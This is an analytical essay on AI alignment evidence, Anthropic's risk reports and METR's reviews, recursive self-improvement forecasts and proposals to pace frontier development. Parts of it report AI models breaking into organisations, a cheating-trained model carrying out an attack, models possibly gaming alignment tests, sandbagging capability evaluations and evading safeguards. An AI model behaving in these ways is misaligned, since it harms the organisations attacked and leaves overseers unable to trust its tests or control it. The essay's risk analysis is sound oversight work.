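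They also trained a model directly on situations very similar to those in the test. Its test scores improved, but its results in separate audits did not. This suggests that a good score is much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the developer has trained on similar situations, and outsiders can rarely check whether it has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests.

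Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic found that its newer models reason with less bias than Mythos 5, although it hadn't been measuring that bias during training. It also took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it further on a wider range of tasks meant to teach good behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the model's average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released version of Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

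But bad behaviour learned in training also spreads to other situations. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its released models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in ways that encourage cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Developers who leave exploitable mistakes in their training tasks may therefore get a model that misbehaves well beyond those tasks.

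Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful about training in general in December 2026. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training can carry over a long way, because Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Until researchers can predict which training will carry over, developers have to test the result, which is difficult.

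### Why limited ability is a temporary reassurance

Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then reviewed the internal version of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

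They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

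The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing. METR has since begun a separate investigation of the four break-ins, with much wider access to records and staff.

Limited ability is a good reason for reassurance while it lasts, because it doesn't require anyone to know what a model would do if it had the chance. A simple calculation shows why:

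risk = chance that it tries × chance that safeguards fail × chance that it is able to succeed

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic, the safeguards would fail half the time, and the model would then have a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The overall risk is 0.005%. If the developers have badly misjudged the model's aims and the chance of an attempt is really 90%, the overall risk is still only 0.045%.

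Suppose a later model has the same aims and faces the same safeguards, but has a 20% chance of succeeding. The risk rises to 1%, or to 9% if the developers are wrong about its aims. An error that hardly mattered for the weaker model now adds eight percentage points to the risk, though the evidence about the model's aims is no worse. A more capable model would probably also be better at evading the safeguards, so both risks would be higher still.

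Anthropic would then have to show that its models wouldn't try to cause a catastrophe or that its safeguards would stop them, and Jurkovic and colleagues weren't convinced by its evidence for either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, this time from AI speeding up its own development. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Developers test for dangerous abilities to learn when a model is no longer too weak to cause a catastrophe, and a model that deliberately did badly on those tests could keep them from finding out in time.

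## Whether there is time between the two stages

If today's models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, they will stay safe only until they become more capable. In 2015 Gates expected institutions to have decades to learn from ordinary automation before superintelligence arrived, a timetable he has since given up. The best reason to doubt that timetable is that AI now does a growing share of AI development.

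### The feedback loop

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. It is "full" when no human takes part. No company has reached that point, but a partial version has begun. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps its developer finish the next model sooner, and the next model can do more of the work. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round also leaves less time to check a model before it helps build its successor.

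The rounds don't have to keep getting shorter, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from an equation that weighs the two effects, for the case where AI does all the research:

growth of A = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are equal, software quality keeps doubling at a steady pace. Each doubling takes longer than the last if β is larger, even with AI doing all the work, and less time if λ is larger.

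With λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, the second 3.0 and the third 2.3. Each is about 24% shorter than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take less than 17 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation stops applying at that point. Li and colleagues offer the dates as illustrations, not forecasts. One estimate of λ ÷ β has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, so it isn't certain that progress would speed up.

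### What could slow it

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, until late October 2026, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI development. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it warned that the earlier pace might have been unusually slow, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80%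 estimate largely on trust.

In informal polls, employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it is useful for seeing how a large gain for individuals can become a much smaller one for a company. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest alone:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 12)

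The company moves twice as fast if *p*, the share of its work that AI speeds up, is about 55%. Even if AI did that 55% infinitely fast, the company would move only 2.2 times as fast. Further acceleration would have to come mostly from the other 45%, which includes waiting for experiments to run and deciding which ones are worth running.

Experiments need chips, and hiring more AI researchers doesn't produce more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that some economists expected extra research labour to achieve little unless computing power also grew faster. The doubling of Anthropic's pace is evidence against that strong view, but chips could still become the limit later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, which the company can't train without more computing power. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had little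 confidence in this. Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but that whether progress then keeps accelerating "could go either way".

AI has also been poor value on some expensive research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July test based on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. Even the best model stopped being cheaper than people once spending reached about $3,300, and the others stopped sooner. The models started from a program that volunteers had already improved 78 times.

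Choosing experiments well would get more research out of scarce chips. Anthropic reports testing this skill on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A model acting as judge rated the next step proposed by Anthropic's best model above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore shows that a model can often avoid people's mistakes, but not that its judgement matches theirs overall.

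When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers find it harder to train models for this kind of work because no program can score a design automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI may therefore speed up work on making models more capable before it helps much with the less clearly defined work of making them safe.

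### Three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes three ways AI development could go. In one, progress stalls because research judgement doesn't improve with more computing power, or because the world runs short of chips and electricity. Society would still change a great deal as companies learned to use existing models, but governments would have more time to adapt than in the other two scenarios. Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of its measurements has levelled off.

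In another scenario, AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks it is heading this way. One obstacle it has already met is that its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The last future is full recursive self-improvement, in which the pace of progress depends on computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods, and people mostly check what an automated laboratory produces. Anthropic is least sure what happens to alignment in this future. Models might solve problems that people couldn't, or small faults might compound as each model builds the next. If 1% of a model's important decisions are faulty and that share grows by 50% with each generation, it reaches about 58% after ten generations. If the share halves each generation instead, it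 falls to about 0.001%. Anthropic concedes that people might not have the tools to tell which was happening.

### What the forecasts measure

The most widely used measure of pace is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold at the earlier rate. If the faster growth continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in a little under two years.

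The trend is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so the error would shift the dates by only about four months.

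Whether the tasks resemble real work matters much more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a simple curve to those four figures gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is far below METR's 27 hours, but the horizon was doubling about every five months.

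The same curve suggests that the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time rose only from about 13 to about 16 minutes, although this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. Naam makes the same objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using company data to argue that reliability on messy work has grown much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. A company can't safely leave research to agents that fail half the time unless it can easily tell which attempts failed.

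Members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, think that a superhuman AI researcher, able to do every part of AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. One member, Eli Lifland, had previously expected it around 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. A single occupation that AI can't automate would delay that second milestone, so AI could transform its own development long before then. METR's findings at Anthropic influenced these predictions more than any other source, so the forecasts rest partly on evidence that the public can't see. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with moving the forecasts earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He advises making plans that would work whether or not the crucial events come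 that soon.

Even if automating all office work took decades, the 2015 timetable wouldn't hold. Models broke into real organisations in 2026 even though they couldn't replace every lawyer and accountant. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. Institutions move more slowly. The last of the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin in August 2028, twenty months from now. If METR's trend continues, there will have been between five and six more doublings by then.

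### When slower progress isn't enough

Slowing AI down does not always let oversight catch up. In an example from Li and colleagues, a growing share of the AI research workforce moves from capability to oversight. The shift is just large enough to turn explosive growth in capability into steady exponential growth. Oversight still falls behind because ideas for improving it get harder to find twice as quickly as ideas for improving capability.

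If both start at 1, their equations give the figures in the third column below. In the last column, the only change is the assumption that ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both fields.

| Capability | Share of AI labour on oversight | Oversight, ideas harder to find | Oversight, ideas equally hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 90% | 13 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 140 | 9,802 |

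With 99% of the labour, oversight reaches either about a seventieth of capability or almost all of it. The example shows that slower growth isn't enough by itself for oversight to keep up, but it doesn't show that oversight will fall behind. Whether it does depends on how hard oversight research is, which nobody has measured. Chan and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to automate than capability because it is harder to measure.

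The model also treats capability and oversight as single quantities, and leaves out data and computing power. It assumes that the ratio of oversight to capability determines whether oversight is adequate. But a company might need only enough oversight to notice that it should stop, in which case a falling ratio could be tolerable for a while.

People might also notice the acceleration too late to act on it. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the original pace, sees every improvement as it happens and accepts a 5% chance of error. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer can distinguish accelerating from steady progress after about 6.6 months, ten months before the explosion in the model. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs 17 months, which leaves less than two. A few large breakthroughs would therefore give much less warning than many small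 ones. Real observers also have far less information than this one.

### Buying time

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The ability to slow development this way doesn't yet exist, because a country that agreed to a limit today couldn't reliably check whether others were keeping to it.

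Amodei took up the idea in September. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that worry researchers. Current models show them, so he expects an extra year or two of alignment work to reduce the risk greatly. He proposed first putting outside evaluators in the companies, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian ones.

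His November essay added speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under these limits, a company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting it help build the next one. Anthropic's first steps include a 14-day trial and a six-week delay in training.

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, these delays come to:

60 to 90 days ÷ 110 ≈ 0.5 to 0.8 of a doubling  
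six weeks (42 days) ÷ 110 ≈ 0.4 of a doubling

These figures don't measure how much progress each delay prevents. The time horizon tracks tested ability on certain tasks, and researchers keep working with the previous model during a delay. They may also save up ideas to use as soon as the delay ends.

Suppose the old model lets a company work at twice its original speed and the new one would raise this to 2.5 times. If the company waits 90 days before using the new model, it makes 180 days' worth of progress at the original speed instead of 225. It can make up the missing 45 in 18 days once it starts using the new model. The wait would set the company back further if the new model were far better than the old one, which is also when people would most want time to examine it.

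Li and colleagues' equations lead to a similar conclusion. If every improvement takes a fixed time to start helping with research, capability never becomes infinite, but it still accelerates. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, software that had become 10 times as good would take about ten months to become 100 times as good, and about another ten months to become 10,000 times as good. A fixed wait is most useful as time for inspection, and its value depends on what inspectors can do in that time. METR needed 11 weeks, most of a 90-day wait, to answer one question about one company.

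### Objections to pacing

Representative Greg Casar thinks a speed limit isn't enough. Reason reported in November that, besides the bill he introduced with Sanders, he wants the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement. He has a point to the extent that a wait mostly postpones the next model. If inspectors can't tell whether that model is safe, they may not know more after 90 days. But lawmakers would have to define how much help from AI is too much, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. Amodei's plan would eventually raise a similar question, because somebody would have to define a "much stronger" model. Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October, and a rule that exempted small steps might not apply to any of them.

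Another objection is that rivals won't wait. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, according to The Indian Express, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front. Anthropic would slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, but training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

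This objection is in tension with Casar's. In the example above, a company with a six-month lead could go through about ten such waits before an equally fast rival caught up, because each sets it back only 18 days. If it stopped all work for 90 days each time, it would lose the lead after two waits. The leader can wait briefly and stay ahead mainly because a short wait slows it so little. A delay long enough to change the outcome would need an agreement that rivals could check.

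Critics such as Sacks also suspect that the plan serves the leading companies. A wait that applies only to the strongest models would at first burden those companies most, but a limit on everyone's speed could stop a challenger from overtaking them. An agreement among competitors to slow down is also the kind of deal that competition law exists to prevent. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

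The suspicion is hard to dispel while the companies decide what outsiders may see. Anthropic has promised six METR staff the kind of access its employees have, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that each company still decides whether to grant such access. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redaction prevents the public from checking the best evidence for slowing down. A government could require companies to show the evidence to officials in confidence, which would protect trade secrets without letting the companies decide what to disclose.
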